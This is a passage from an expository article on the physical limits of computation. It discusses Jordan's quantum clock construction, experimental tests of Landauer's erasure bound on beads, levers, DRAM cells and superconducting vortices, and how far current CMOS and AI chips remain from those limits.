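A reversible computer would avoid much of this, since it reduces the number of bits erased rather than the energy needed to erase each one. Krauss and Starkman accepted that slow reversible computing could in principle make the heat per computation arbitrarily small. But they argued that a civilisation with finite memory has to erase old data to make room for new observations, and concluded that it could not use much less than kT per computation.

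That conclusion goes too far, because a long reversible computation may erase only its input and answer. Krauss and Starkman's more general argument is about memory. A machine with n bits has 2ⁿ states, so a reversible machine that keeps running without new data must eventually return to an earlier state. They would not call this endless repetition life. Finite memory therefore limits the number of different operations, but not the total number.

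According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied in 2007 that the core of his argument survives if analog computers replace digital ones, but he had already acknowledged that it fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Krauss and Starkman noted that the limits they had found would take effect only after more than 10⁵⁰ years.

### Jordan's counterexample

Lloyd's figures for speed count changes to an orthogonal state. Treating them as limits on logic operations assumes that every operation takes the computer to a new orthogonal state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described quantum computers for which this assumption is false.

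The assumption had seemed safe because each logic gate in a conventional computer does bring the machine to an orthogonal state, and a typical gate in a quantum computer comes very close to doing so. Also, a system with a small spread in energy cannot do anything at a sharply defined moment, so the order of its operations should become uncertain if they follow one another too quickly. But Jordan noted that Bennett and Landauer had conjectured in 1985 that energy might not limit speed in this way.

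His machine applies a fixed list of G gates to quantum bits, or qubits, which can be in superpositions of 0 and 1. It works in four steps.

1. Add a clock register, a row of qubits of which exactly one is 1. The position of the 1 records how many gates have acted. The forces between the qubits are arranged so that the next gate acts on the data whenever the 1 moves a place to the right, and is undone whenever the 1 moves back.

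2. Add G gates that do nothing before the real ones and G more after them. The clock now has about 3G positions.

3. Put the clock into a broad wavepacket, a superposition spread over the first G positions and moving to the right. Only the idle gates act in this stretch, so the data are in their starting state at every one of these positions.

4. Leave the system alone. The wavepacket travels along the row much as a free particle would, passing through the middle third, where the real gates act, and into the last third. All the real gates have acted by then, so the data register contains the answer wherever the 1 turns out to be.

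If the clock had started at a single definite position, each step would have taken it to an orthogonal state. But a broad packet hardly changes when it moves by one place. For instance, a packet spread evenly over 1,000 positions still covers 999 of them after one step, so the overlap between the two states is 99.9%. The packet has to travel its whole width before its state is orthogonal to the initial one. On the way to the end, it passes through only about three mutually orthogonal states, covering the first, middle and last thirds of the row, whether G is a thousand or a billion.

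The timing argument fails because the uncertainties are linked. The time at which a particular gate acts is uncertain, but the 1 cannot reach position 500 without passing position 499, so the gates always act in the right order.

A broad wavepacket also has very little energy. With forces of fixed strength, both the average energy above the minimum and the spread in energy fall as 1/G². The packet takes a time proportional to G² to finish, so the clock speed, in gates per second, falls as 1/G. The ratio of clock speed to energy therefore grows in proportion to G.

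Jordan gave a second version in which the packet keeps its shape as it moves. The clock speed stays constant as G increases, while the energy spread falls as 1/G. But the average energy is not close to the minimum, so this version is mainly a counterexample to limits based on the energy spread.

| When G becomes ten times larger | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in energy | falls 100-fold | falls 10-fold |
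| Time for the whole computation | rises 100-fold | rises 10-fold |
| Gates per second | falls 10-fold | stays the same |
| Gates per second divided by spread in energy | rises 10-fold | rises 10-fold |
| Orthogonal states passed through | stays the same | stays the same |

The packet in the first version spreads as it travels, so some of it may not have reached the final stretch when the computation should be over. Jordan calculated that with 2G idle gates on each side and a suitable starting packet, the probability that a measurement at the end will show all the real gates complete is at least 88%. No force in his design needs to involve more than four qubits, and the machine can be laid out on a flat surface with these qubits near one another.

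This requires a longer row of clock qubits, one for every position. Jordan found that a clock can use fewer qubits if several of them are 1 at the same time. A clock with a million steps needs only 1,415 qubits if exactly two are 1 at any time, but the forces then have to act on six qubits at once, and he did not find a way to keep those six close together.

### Which inference fails

The reasoning behind Lloyd's limit has two parts. For a system with average energy E that runs for a time T,

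changes to an orthogonal state ≤ 4ET/h,

gates ≤ changes to an orthogonal state.

The first line follows from the Margolus–Levitin theorem, and Jordan's machines obey it. In the first version, E falls as 1/G² and T rises as G², so ET stays constant, as does the number of orthogonal states. The second line is an assumption, and it fails because G gates can act while the system passes through only three orthogonal states. Jordan's paper gives the theorem's minimum time as h/2E, whereas the 1998 theorem gives h/4E. This factor of two does not affect his argument, because the ratio of gates to orthogonal states has no upper limit.

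Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second therefore still limits the rate at which a kilogram of matter can pass through distinct states. It also limits the rate of operations for any machine that enters a new orthogonal state with every gate, as conventional computers do. Neither this figure nor the 10¹²⁰ operations for the universe, when read as an upper limit, is a proven limit on the gates of every possible computer.

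### What still limits the speed

In Jordan's machines, the ratio of speed to energy grows because the energy falls. The speed does not rise, so he did not show that a computer can run arbitrarily fast. To make the clock faster as G grows while holding the energy constant, one would have to multiply the strength of every force by about G² in the first version and by about G in the second. Jordan left open whether some other design could combine unlimited speed with limited energy and limited forces. If none can, the strength of the forces between qubits sets a separate limit on speed.

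The forces in ordinary matter do have a definite strength. Lloyd had calculated that when two particles with the charge of an electron perform a gate through their electrical repulsion, the gate takes about 215 times as long as light needs to travel between them, whatever the distance.

Distance also limits gate speed, because a gate on two qubits cannot finish before a signal has passed from one to the other. If qubits have a maximum density ρ and signals have a maximum speed v, a gate takes at least about 1/(ρ^(1/3)v). For qubits 0.2 nanometres apart, roughly the spacing of atoms in a solid, and signals at the speed of light, this minimum is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Two qubits chosen at random from a computer of n qubits are typically n^(1/3) times further apart than neighbouring ones, so the minimum time for a gate between them is longer by the same factor.

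Jordan thought it unlikely that the universe permits unlimited computing speed, but concluded that proving this would require assumptions about information density and signal speed as well as a limit on energy. He warned against simply taking the Bekenstein bound as the maximum density and combining it with the speed of light, because when gravity and quantum effects are both strong, it may no longer be clear what it means for two qubits to be in separate places. He also did not know whether a machine with very little energy could be protected against noise and imperfections in its construction.

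## 2012–2026: measuring the heat of erasure

The first experiments to test the Landauer bound on single bits date from 2012, more than fifty years after Landauer's paper. The heat at the bound, 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, would raise the temperature of a glass bead two micrometres across by less than a billionth of a kelvin. Experimenters therefore usually work out the heat from an object's motion instead of using a thermometer. If they know the force on the object at every moment and can track its position, they can add up the work done on it. If the object's average energy is the same afterwards as before, all of that work has turned into heat.

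### Tests of the bound, 2012–2018

For *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), Antoine Bérut and five co-authors used a bead of this size floating in water. A laser beam that switched rapidly between two nearby points held the bead at one of them, so the bead's position could represent 0 or 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the points, dragged water past the bead to push it to one side, and restored the barrier. They followed the same steps wherever the bead started. The more slowly they pushed, the less heat the bead released, and in the slowest runs the average heat levelled off at kT ln 2. At the most reliable settings, the bead ended on the correct side more than nine times out of ten.

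The error rate matters because an unreliable erasure destroys less information. If the wrong value remains with probability ε, the minimum heat is

kT [ln 2 + ε ln ε + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)].

An erasure that fails one time in ten must release at least 0.37 kT of heat, compared with 0.69 kT for a perfect erasure. A low measured heat therefore means little unless the experimenters also report how often the erasure worked.

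Landauer also claimed that operations which lose no information have no minimum heat. Alexei Orlov and four co-authors tested this in *Experimental Test of Landauer's Principle at the Sub-kBT Level* (2012), with a bit stored as the voltage on a capacitor. An operator who has a copy of the bit knows whether the voltage is positive or negative and can bring it gradually to zero. Such operations dissipated less than kT. Without a copy, the operator does not know which way to change the voltage, and discharging the capacitor abruptly turns all its stored energy into heat. That heat is far more than kT ln 2, so the experiment showed the difference between the two kinds of operation but did not test the exact value of the bound.

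Yonggun Jun and colleagues measured the work of erasure precisely in *High-Precision Test of Landauer's Principle in a Feedback Trap* (2014). In a feedback trap, a camera records a particle's position, and a computer repeatedly applies the force that the particle would feel at that point in an imaginary landscape. The experimenters can choose almost any landscape, including one with a barrier so high that the particle hardly ever crosses it by accident. For slow erasures, the average work approached 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, which agrees with the theoretical 0.69 kT. Similar manipulations that left both positions possible took almost no work. Some individual erasures took less than kT ln 2 because thermal motion pushed the particle the right way, but this is consistent with the bound, which applies only to the average.

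In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (2016), Hong, Lambson and colleagues erased bits stored in tiny magnets, each magnetised in one of two opposite directions. A magnetic field at right angles to both directions lowered the energy barrier between them, and a second field, along one of the two directions, then tipped the magnet that way. They found the work by comparing the magnetisation with the applied fields throughout the cycle. An earlier version, *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014), reported dissipated energy within two standard deviations of the bound. This evidence is less precise than the feedback trap's, but it comes from a kind of device that computers already use for storage.

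In 2018 L. L. Yan and colleagues tested Landauer's principle on a single trapped ion in *Single-Atom Demonstration of the Quantum Landauer Principle*. Two of the ion's internal states formed the bit, and its vibration served as the surroundings. Such a small environment does not stay at one temperature when it absorbs heat, and it can remain correlated with the bit. The experiment confirmed an exact equation that theorists had derived for this case. The heat divided by kT equals the entropy the bit loses, plus one term for the remaining correlation and another for how far the environment has moved from its original thermal state. Neither extra term can be negative, so the usual bound follows.

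### Erasing a bit for less than kT ln 2

The tests described so far used memories whose two states were equivalent. Landauer's analysis had left out memories in which one state has more entropy than the other. In 2016 the laboratory that ran the feedback trap experiment tested such a memory, with valleys of different shapes, and found that erasing it could take less than kT ln 2 of work on average.

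The one-particle gas shows how this is possible. Suppose that the left compartment, representing 0, takes up four fifths of the box and the right compartment only one fifth. The data are random, so the particle is equally likely to be in either. The operator resets the memory to 0 in two stages:

1. Slide the partition slowly to the middle. A particle on the right expands from a fifth of the box to half of it and does kT ln 2.5 of work. A particle on the left has to be squeezed from four fifths to half, which takes kT ln 1.6. The average gain is 0.22 kT.
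2. Remove the partition and slowly push the particle into the left four fifths of the box. This takes kT ln 1.25, which is also 0.22 kT.

The net work is zero, but storing the random data also takes work. If the memory starts at 0, writing a 1 means squeezing the particle from four fifths of the box into one fifth, which takes kT ln 4 of work. Half of the bits are 1s, so writing takes kT ln 2 per bit on average. The full cycle of writing and erasing therefore still turns kT ln 2 of work into heat, as the second law requires. Resetting this memory to 1 would take 2 kT ln 2, because the particle has to end up in the small compartment.

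The experimenters also found that two almost identical procedures could need different amounts of work, however slowly they ran. Only one of them went through the same stages when reversed in time. In the gas, an operator who leaves out the first stage loses the 0.22 kT that it would have provided, and running the process more slowly does not recover it.

Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, later got below the bound with a symmetric memory. They stored a bit in the position of a tiny lever that vibrates 1,270 times a second. A voltage pulls the lever's resting point to the left or right, and a controller reverses the voltage whenever the lever crosses the midpoint, which creates two energy valleys. To erase the bit, they merged the valleys over one second, moved the merged valley to the left over another second, and then restored the two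 valleys. The average work was kT ln 2.

They then made the controller wait until the lever had passed the midpoint by a small distance, 0.17 times the typical size of its thermal motion. The average work fell to 0.54 kT, or 78% of the bound. Reversing the voltage slightly early raised the average work to about 0.9 kT.

The controller's delay in switching valleys cools the lever. After the lever passes the midpoint, it climbs further up the side of its valley and slows down as its kinetic energy becomes potential energy. When the controller switches valleys, the lever is lower on the side of the new one, and the difference in energy goes into the electrical apparatus. Repeated crossings bring the lever's effective temperature below room temperature, which reduces the work needed to erase the memory.

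The controller acts as Maxwell's demon. To apply the right threshold, it has to store which valley the lever was last in, and the measured work does not include the work needed to erase that record. Dago and Bellon illustrate this with an extremely long delay. The lever would then stay in its valley until the valleys merged, and the measured work would be zero. But the controller's memory would still contain one random bit, and erasing it would take kT ln 2 of work.

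### The cost of haste

A faster erasure dissipates more. When the erasure is slow but not infinitely slow, the average work is approximately

W = kT ln 2 + A/τ,

where τ is the time allowed and A depends on the device and the procedure. According to Dago, Ciliberto and Bellon (2023), in *Adiabatic computing for optimal thermodynamic efficiency of information processing*, the extra work is proportional both to the speed and to the damping, the friction that makes the memory settle. This is why the lever can be much faster than a bead in water. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, reached the bound with a lever in as little as 100 milliseconds.

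Dago and Bellon's measurements without the delayed switching give a complete example. Their best fit is

W/kT = (1.00 ± 0.02) ln 2 + (0.87 ± 0.05) × (2.5 ms)/τ.

Here τ is the duration of each half of the erasure, and 2.5 milliseconds is the time the lever takes to settle. The extra work is therefore about 2.2 kT/τ, with τ in milliseconds.

| Time for the whole erasure | Extra work | Total work | Total compared with the bound |
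|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.002 kT | 0.70 kT | 1.00 |
| 20 milliseconds | 0.22 kT | 0.91 kT | 1.31 |
| 6.3 milliseconds | 0.69 kT | 1.39 kT | 2.0 |

Slowing the erasure a hundredfold, from 20 milliseconds to 2 seconds, saves about a quarter of the energy. Slowing it further saves almost nothing, because the first term does not shrink. A logically reversible operation has no first term. If its extra work followed the same rule, slowing it a hundredfold would save 99% of the energy, and slowing it further would keep reducing what remained.

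Reducing a memory's damping seems to allow fast erasure with little work, but it also reduces the heat the memory exchanges with its surroundings, as *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) notes. Fast erasures warm the memory, and the heat builds up if they follow one another without a pause. A hotter memory takes more work to erase, and eventually its thermal motion can carry it over the barrier and spoil the result.

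Quantum effects can further increase the work needed to erase a bit. In *Extra cost of erasure due to quantum lifetime broadening* (2025), Dunlop, Cerisola and colleagues calculated this increase for a quantum dot, a speck of material where the presence or absence of one electron represents the bit. An operator can empty the dot by raising its energy level until the electron leaves for a nearby electrode. But if electrons hop on and off quickly, the level spreads over a range of energies. Part of that range remains low enough for an electron to occupy, so the operator has to raise the level further, which takes more work.

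The spread in energy is about ħ times the hopping rate. At 0.1 kelvin, it exceeds kT when the rate is above roughly 13 billion hops per second. Rapid hopping allows fast erasure, so in this device speed can raise the minimum work itself. Dunlop and colleagues found theoretically that this effect, together with any voltage across the dot, may require significantly more work than the thermal minimum. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the dot is connected to its electrodes.

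### Why a DRAM cell misses the bound

A computer's main working memory is usually DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory. Each cell stores a bit as electric charge on a capacitor, which a transistor connects to a wire called the bitline. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) built and tested a silicon cell with a sensor that could count single electrons on the capacitor. They erased a bit 1,998 times at 300 kelvin. For each electron that hopped between the capacitor and the bitline, they calculated the heat from the energy difference between the two.

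The cell had as much time as it needed to settle, and the voltage changed slowly, but the heat was always above the Landauer bound.

The erasure begins by connecting the capacitor to the bitline at a voltage midway between those for 0 and 1. In one series of runs, a cell holding a 1 had on average 3.7 more electrons than at this midpoint, and a cell holding a 0 had 3.7 fewer. Electrons flow out of or into the capacitor until it reaches the midpoint, and its excess energy turns into heat. This excess is 0.0082 eV × 3.7², or about 4.3 kT, which is six times the bound. The next step, slowly charging the capacitor to 1, adds very little heat.

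Going more slowly does not help with the first step, because nothing controls it once the connection is open. In the experiment, cells that started at 0 and cells that started at 1 discharged at different speeds but released the same total heat. A bead with two equally deep valleys, by contrast, can rest in either one. With random data it is already in thermal equilibrium, so a slow erasure can keep it close to equilibrium throughout. A capacitor has only one valley, and the bitline voltage sets its position, so no single voltage makes both the charge for 0 and the charge for 1 stable.

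NTT (2026), the company where Shimizu's group works, calls this thermal instability in retaining information and lists it as a cause of excess energy use, separate from high speed and surrounding circuitry. The same instability makes DRAM volatile, since stored charge tends to leak away. The instability causes excess energy use only because the procedure does not depend on the bit's value. An operator with a copy of the bit could set the bitline to match the stored charge before connecting it, then bring the voltage gradually to the midpoint, as in Orlov's experiment.

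Thermal motion makes the number of electrons fluctuate, so the charges for 0 and 1 must be further apart to make errors rarer, and the discharge then releases more heat. In *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure*, Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) showed that this heat is ½z²kT for capacitors on which many different numbers of electrons are likely, where z is the distance from the midpoint, in standard deviations, that gives the required error rate. The heat does not depend on the size of the capacitor.

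| Chance of error | Landauer bound | Minimum for a DRAM cell | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.37 kT | 0.82 kT | 2.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.64 kT | 2.7 kT | 4.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 kT | 4.8 kT | 7.0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.69 kT | 11 kT | 16 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.69 kT | 25 kT | 36 |

Once errors are rare, making them rarer barely changes the Landauer bound but keeps raising the minimum for the DRAM cell. Shimizu and his co-authors have measured only this circuit, but they expect similar constraints in many others made of transistors and capacitors.

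The 2026 calculation also shows how a DRAM cell could approach the bound. If adding one electron takes several times kT of energy, the capacitor almost always holds one of two numbers of electrons. At the midpoint voltage it is equally likely to hold either, so random data are in equilibrium. With an error rate of 2.6%, the cell from the experiment would come close to the bound below about 25 kelvin. At room temperature, it would need a capacitance of less than one attofarad (10⁻¹⁸ farads), which is less than a tenth of its actual value. But the two stored values would then differ by only about one electron, which is much harder for ordinary circuits to read.

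In *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, Chen and Limmer (2026) modelled DRAM and SRAM, the faster memory used inside processors. They found that DRAM dissipates least when it runs very slowly. This fits the measurements, since slow charging removes the avoidable heat and leaves the heat of the discharge.

### A superconducting vortex

In September 2026, Fridman, Keren and colleagues published results from a much colder memory, at 4.2 kelvin, in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (*Nature Communications*). The memory uses a vortex, a tiny whirl of current in a superconductor that carries a fixed amount of magnetic flux. Irregularities in the material hold the vortex in place. When two of these places are a few nanometres or tens of nanometres apart, the vortex can sit in either one, and its position represents a bit.

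The experimenters sent an alternating current through a strip of niobium, which pushed the vortex back and forth, and followed its movement with a magnetic sensor on the tip of a microscope. A vortex that moves exactly in step with the force returns all the energy it receives. One that has to jump over a barrier lags behind, and the lag gives the work per cycle:

W = πFl,

where F is the largest force and l is the size of the lagging part of the motion along the direction of the force. In one example, a force of 93 femtonewtons (93 × 10⁻¹⁵ newtons) and a lag of 3.2 nanometres give 9.3 × 10⁻²² joules, or 23 times the Landauer bound at that temperature. For the easiest pair of sites, the work per cycle was as low as four times the bound.

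These cycles were not erasures, because the current drove the vortex back and forth continuously, so its side was known before each crossing. An erasure needs one crossing for half of random bits and none for the other half, which already have the right value. When the drive is fast enough that the vortex does not hop at random, an erasure should therefore take, on average, a quarter of the work of a full cycle. Fridman and colleagues simulated an erasure on this basis, starting from a random bit, and obtained about five times the bound at 150,000 cycles per second. They expect roughly ten times the bound at speeds up to 250 million cycles per second, far beyond what their equipment could reach.

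At very low frequencies, the measured work per cycle fell below the bound. The vortex had time at these frequencies to hop between the two sites by itself, so the first part of the cycle confined it to one site and the next part let it become random again. This second part recovered the work spent confining the vortex, as happens when Bennett's erasure of a random bit runs in reverse.

*'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports that one of the journal's referees opposed publication of the final version because the work done was inferred, not measured. The same objection to the method would apply to most experiments in the field, since the bead experiments also calculated work from force and position. Direct measurement was hardly possible here because, at 150,000 cycles per second, the vortex would release about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, hundreds of times less than the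 most sensitive local thermometer could detect. The objection is stronger against the figure of five times Landauer's limit, because nobody has carried out the erasure it describes. Yonathan Anahory, who led the research with Fridman, told the news agency JNS that the memory "can run at approximately five times Landauer's limit". JNS's *Israeli research could pave way for more energy-efficient computing* adds that the measurements do not directly demonstrate an erasure.

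Another difficulty is that the vortex hops by itself between the two sites used for the simulation about 7,000 times a second, so the bit would be lost within a fraction of a millisecond. Another pair of sites in the same study would hold a bit for longer than the age of the universe, but a full cycle there took about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and a quarter of that is nearly 190 times the bound. The laser experiment lowered the barrier before tilting the landscape, but the current can only tilt it. A vortex that escapes from a deep site therefore falls a long way into the next one and releases the energy difference as heat.

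The low temperature does not reduce the total energy either, because the refrigerator also uses energy. If the heat goes into a room at 300 kelvin, the total is at least 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per bit, five times the bound at that temperature. The vortex memory is therefore most likely to be useful next to equipment that has to be cold anyway, such as some quantum computers.

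## How far today's chips stand from the limits

Laboratory experiments using a bead in water or a vibrating lever can erase a bit while dissipating close to kT ln 2 of energy. A commercial processor dissipates tens or hundreds of millions of times as much on a single floating-point operation. The gap has been narrowing for eighty years, and researchers disagree about how much further ordinary chips can narrow it.

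### Efficiency since 1946

The long rise in computing efficiency is known as Koomey's law. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites figures for it in which the number of FLOPs per joule dissipated doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. The first period contains 36 doublings, or a factor of about 70 billion. Growth at the slower pace until 2023 multiplies that by about 370, for a total of about 25 trillion. Ho and colleagues estimate the improvement since ENIAC, the American computer of 1946, at roughly a quadrillion, which is forty times larger. Neither figure is exact, because "one computation" did not mean the same thing in 1946 as it does now.

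Chips for AI have improved faster than the recent average. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that the energy efficiency of leading AI processors doubles about every two years. Epoch AI still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year on its page *AI energy use*, which has entries up to September 2026, and adds that demand for computation has grown faster than efficiency.

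These trends rest largely on manufacturers' specifications, but the Green500 list ranks supercomputers by their measured efficiency at solving a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers. Its third-placed machine reached 69.1 billion FLOPs per joule in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024) and 69.4 billion in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026). The leader in June, a French machine called KAIROS, reached 73.3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that the ten most efficient machines kept their places in November. This is weak evidence that the technology has stalled, because the top three all use NVIDIA's GH200, which is of the same generation as the H100 chip. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports that the list's organisers blame AI data centres for buying up the newer parts.

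Better transistors account for only half of the long-term gain in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) compares two world-leading supercomputers, ASCI Red from 1997 and Frontier from 2022, and finds that efficiency rose by a factor of 41,570. The paper attributes a factor of 200 to lower energy per gate, which fell from about 1,000 attojoules to about 5 (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). The remaining factor of 208 came from architecture, meaning how the designers arranged and used the gates.

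### What the makers specify in 2026

Dividing a chip's FLOPs per second by its watts gives FLOPs per joule. The NVIDIA datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second at up to 700 watts, but this figure assumes sparsity, a mode that counts skipped multiplications by zero as operations. Without sparsity the rate is half as high, which at 700 watts gives 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs per joule.

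The next table does the same division for newer hardware, in trillions of operations per joule.

| Hardware | Power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,000 W (estimate) | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 700 W (estimate) | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 W | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, whole site | 100 MW | 1.6 | 7.0 | 14 |

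The speeds for the Google, Amazon and Microsoft chips come from a comparison that Microsoft published and heise online's *Microsoft Azure* reprinted. The comparison estimates Maia's power at 880 watts, but Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives 750 watts. At 880 watts, the chip's 4-bit figure would drop to 11.5.

The last row describes a data centre instead of a chip. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin processors at 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second for training AI models. Its figure for running them is 2 × 10²¹, but Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputer hardware, assumes that it includes a gain from sparsity. A site also has to power other equipment, and Epoch AI found that the main processors use about 40% of the power in AI data centres. At that share, a site full of H100s would perform about 0.6 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, a little over a third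 of the Rubin figure.

All of these are peak rates, so real programs get less from each joule.

Much of the recent progress comes from using shorter numbers. Maia performs four times as many operations per second in 8-bit format as in 16-bit, and twice as many in 4-bit as in 8-bit. Multiplying two numbers takes work proportional to the square of their length, so each halving of the length would give a factor of four. Moving the digits takes work proportional to the length, which may be why going from 8-bit to 4-bit gains only a factor of two.

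### Gates, FLOPs and memory in units of kT ln 2

Ho and colleagues collected typical energies for processor operations, though they warn that these vary with hardware and task. A femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

| Event | Energy | Multiple of kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage through one transistor in 100 picoseconds | about 1 attojoule | 350 |
| Switching a gate | 100 attojoules to 100 femtojoules | 35,000 to 35 million |
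| One 16-bit FLOP, arithmetic only | about 150 femtojoules | 50 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 600 femtojoules | 210 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP on an H100, everything included | 710 femtojoules | 250 million |
| Reading a bit from DRAM | about 5 picojoules | 1.7 billion |

A FLOP involves many irreversible steps, so comparing it with a single erasure overstates the gap. The 121 ANDs in a schoolbook 16-bit multiplication, at a minimum of 0.82 kT each, come to about 100 kT. The H100 dissipates 1.7 million times as much per FLOP.

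The 250 million in the table can be split into the number of switches per operation and the energy per switch. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Dividing their product by the chip's 16-bit speed gives about 148,000 transistors for each operation completed, a figure Ho and colleagues also use. If a typical 10% of them switch in any cycle, each operation takes 14,800 switches. Spreading 710 femtojoules over these leaves 48 attojoules per switch, including its share of the wiring, or nearly 17,000 times kT ln 2. The chip is therefore far above the Landauer bound about equally because each operation takes thousands of switches and because each switch uses thousands of times the minimum energy.

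Ho and colleagues estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800 transistors. The overhead consists of transistors that store data, handle other number formats or control the flow of data.

Memory access takes more energy than arithmetic. Reading one 16-bit number from DRAM at 5 picojoules per bit takes 80 picojoules, as much as 110 complete operations on an H100. A processor can keep the energy per operation low only if it uses each number many times. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chip has to do about 590 operations for every number it fetches. At 5 picojoules per bit, fetching would still account for 134 of the chip's 700 watts.

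### Why a switch costs so much

Almost all processors use CMOS, a technology in which pairs of transistors connect each output either to the supply voltage or to ground. The output wire and the transistors it controls act as a capacitor. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V from a fixed supply draws CV² of energy. Half of it turns into heat during charging, and the other half is stored until the output returns to ground, when it also turns into heat. Each transition therefore dissipates ½CV². This loss does not depend on how well the transistors conduct. Avoiding it requires changing the supply voltage gradually, as adiabatic circuits do.

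Lowering V is the most effective remedy, because the energy depends on the square of V, but heat limits how low it can go. A transistor that is off still passes some current, because thermal motion lifts a few electrons over the barrier meant to stop them. At room temperature, changing the voltage by 60 millivolts changes this current at most tenfold. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts for a working CMOS gate, which equals 2(kT/e) ln 2, where e is the charge of an electron. At that voltage, a transistor passes only four times as much current when on as when off. A chip with billions of such transistors would need so much error correction that the energy saving would probably disappear.

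Leakage raises the practical minimum further. A circuit at very low voltage runs slowly, so it leaks for longer during each operation. Studies of small circuits put the most efficient voltage at about 0.2 volts, but some researchers argue that real chips need at least 0.5. Today's chips use about 0.7.

The other factor, the capacitance C, now comes mostly from wires. A chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which has hardly changed in more than a decade of shrinking transistors. Making wires thinner doesn't lower it much, because they also sit closer together. At 0.7 volts, switching a one-centimetre wire takes 0.49 picojoules, close to the figure in the table for sending a bit across a chip. A 2004 study found that wires already accounted for half of processors' switching energy.

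Engineers once expected leakage to exceed all of this. At 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor, which some studies report, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would lose 520 watts to leakage even while idle. Transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel leak far less, and one measurement of such transistors implies about a hundredth of a watt for the whole chip.

### A model of the limit for CMOS

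Ho and colleagues turned these considerations into an estimate of the best efficiency CMOS could ever reach. Their model adds up two kinds of energy dissipated per operation:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V².

The first term covers the transistors, where Q_S is the heat per switch and N_T is the number of switches. The second covers the wires, where C_L is the capacitance per metre, L is the average length of a charged wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. The second term uses the full CV² to count both charging and discharging.

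For Q_S, the paper starts from the Landauer bound but gives its value at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT rather than kT ln 2. The error is harmless because the paper then multiplies by 10 to 100 for reliability. The final range, based partly on earlier studies, is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 7 to 240 kT. The low end looks optimistic because thermal motion supplies 7 kT about once in a thousand tries, far too often for a processor.

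The estimate of N_T starts from a published design for multiplying two 4-bit whole numbers. The design has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, which need 368 transistors in total. The estimate rounds this down to 300 because designers can usually trim a complete circuit. If a tenth of those transistors switch during each operation, an operation takes 30 switches. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for control and reliability, with all of them switching.

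The wire term has four ranges:

- The capacitance runs from today's value down to a tenth of it, although the industry's roadmap expects no fall in the next 15 years.
- The wire length per transistor, about 240 nanometres in an H100, could fall to between 190 and 12.5 nanometres. The lower value assumes transistor gates 0.5 nanometres long, about the width of one repeating unit of a silicon crystal.
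- The number of wires is the same as the number of switches, 30 to 3,000.
- The voltage lies between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

Leakage has no separate term. With the best transistors considered, a chip of 80 billion transistors would lose millionths of a watt to leakage, which matters only if the other two terms are at their most favourable.

Taking the geometric middle of every range gives 52 attojoules for the transistors and 55 for the wires, so eliminating either one entirely would only halve the total. The sum corresponds to 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges and obtained a lower average, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, because a high value for either the transistors or the wires is enough to make the efficiency low. The spread is a factor of five in each direction.

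Dividing the estimate by 16, the square of the ratio of lengths, converts it from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers and gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. That is 207 times the efficiency of an H100. Running for a year on as much energy as the world used in 2021, chips this efficient could do about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations.

This number is a forecast about one technology, not a law of physics. Even a chip that performed 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule would dissipate 74,000 times kT ln 2 per 4-bit operation. The model leaves out circuits that recover their energy, optical links, analog computing and memory that computes in place, any of which could change the forecast.

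### The gap in 2026

Applying the same rule to the hardware in the earlier table shows how many times more efficient each device could become before reaching the limit Ho and colleagues estimated.
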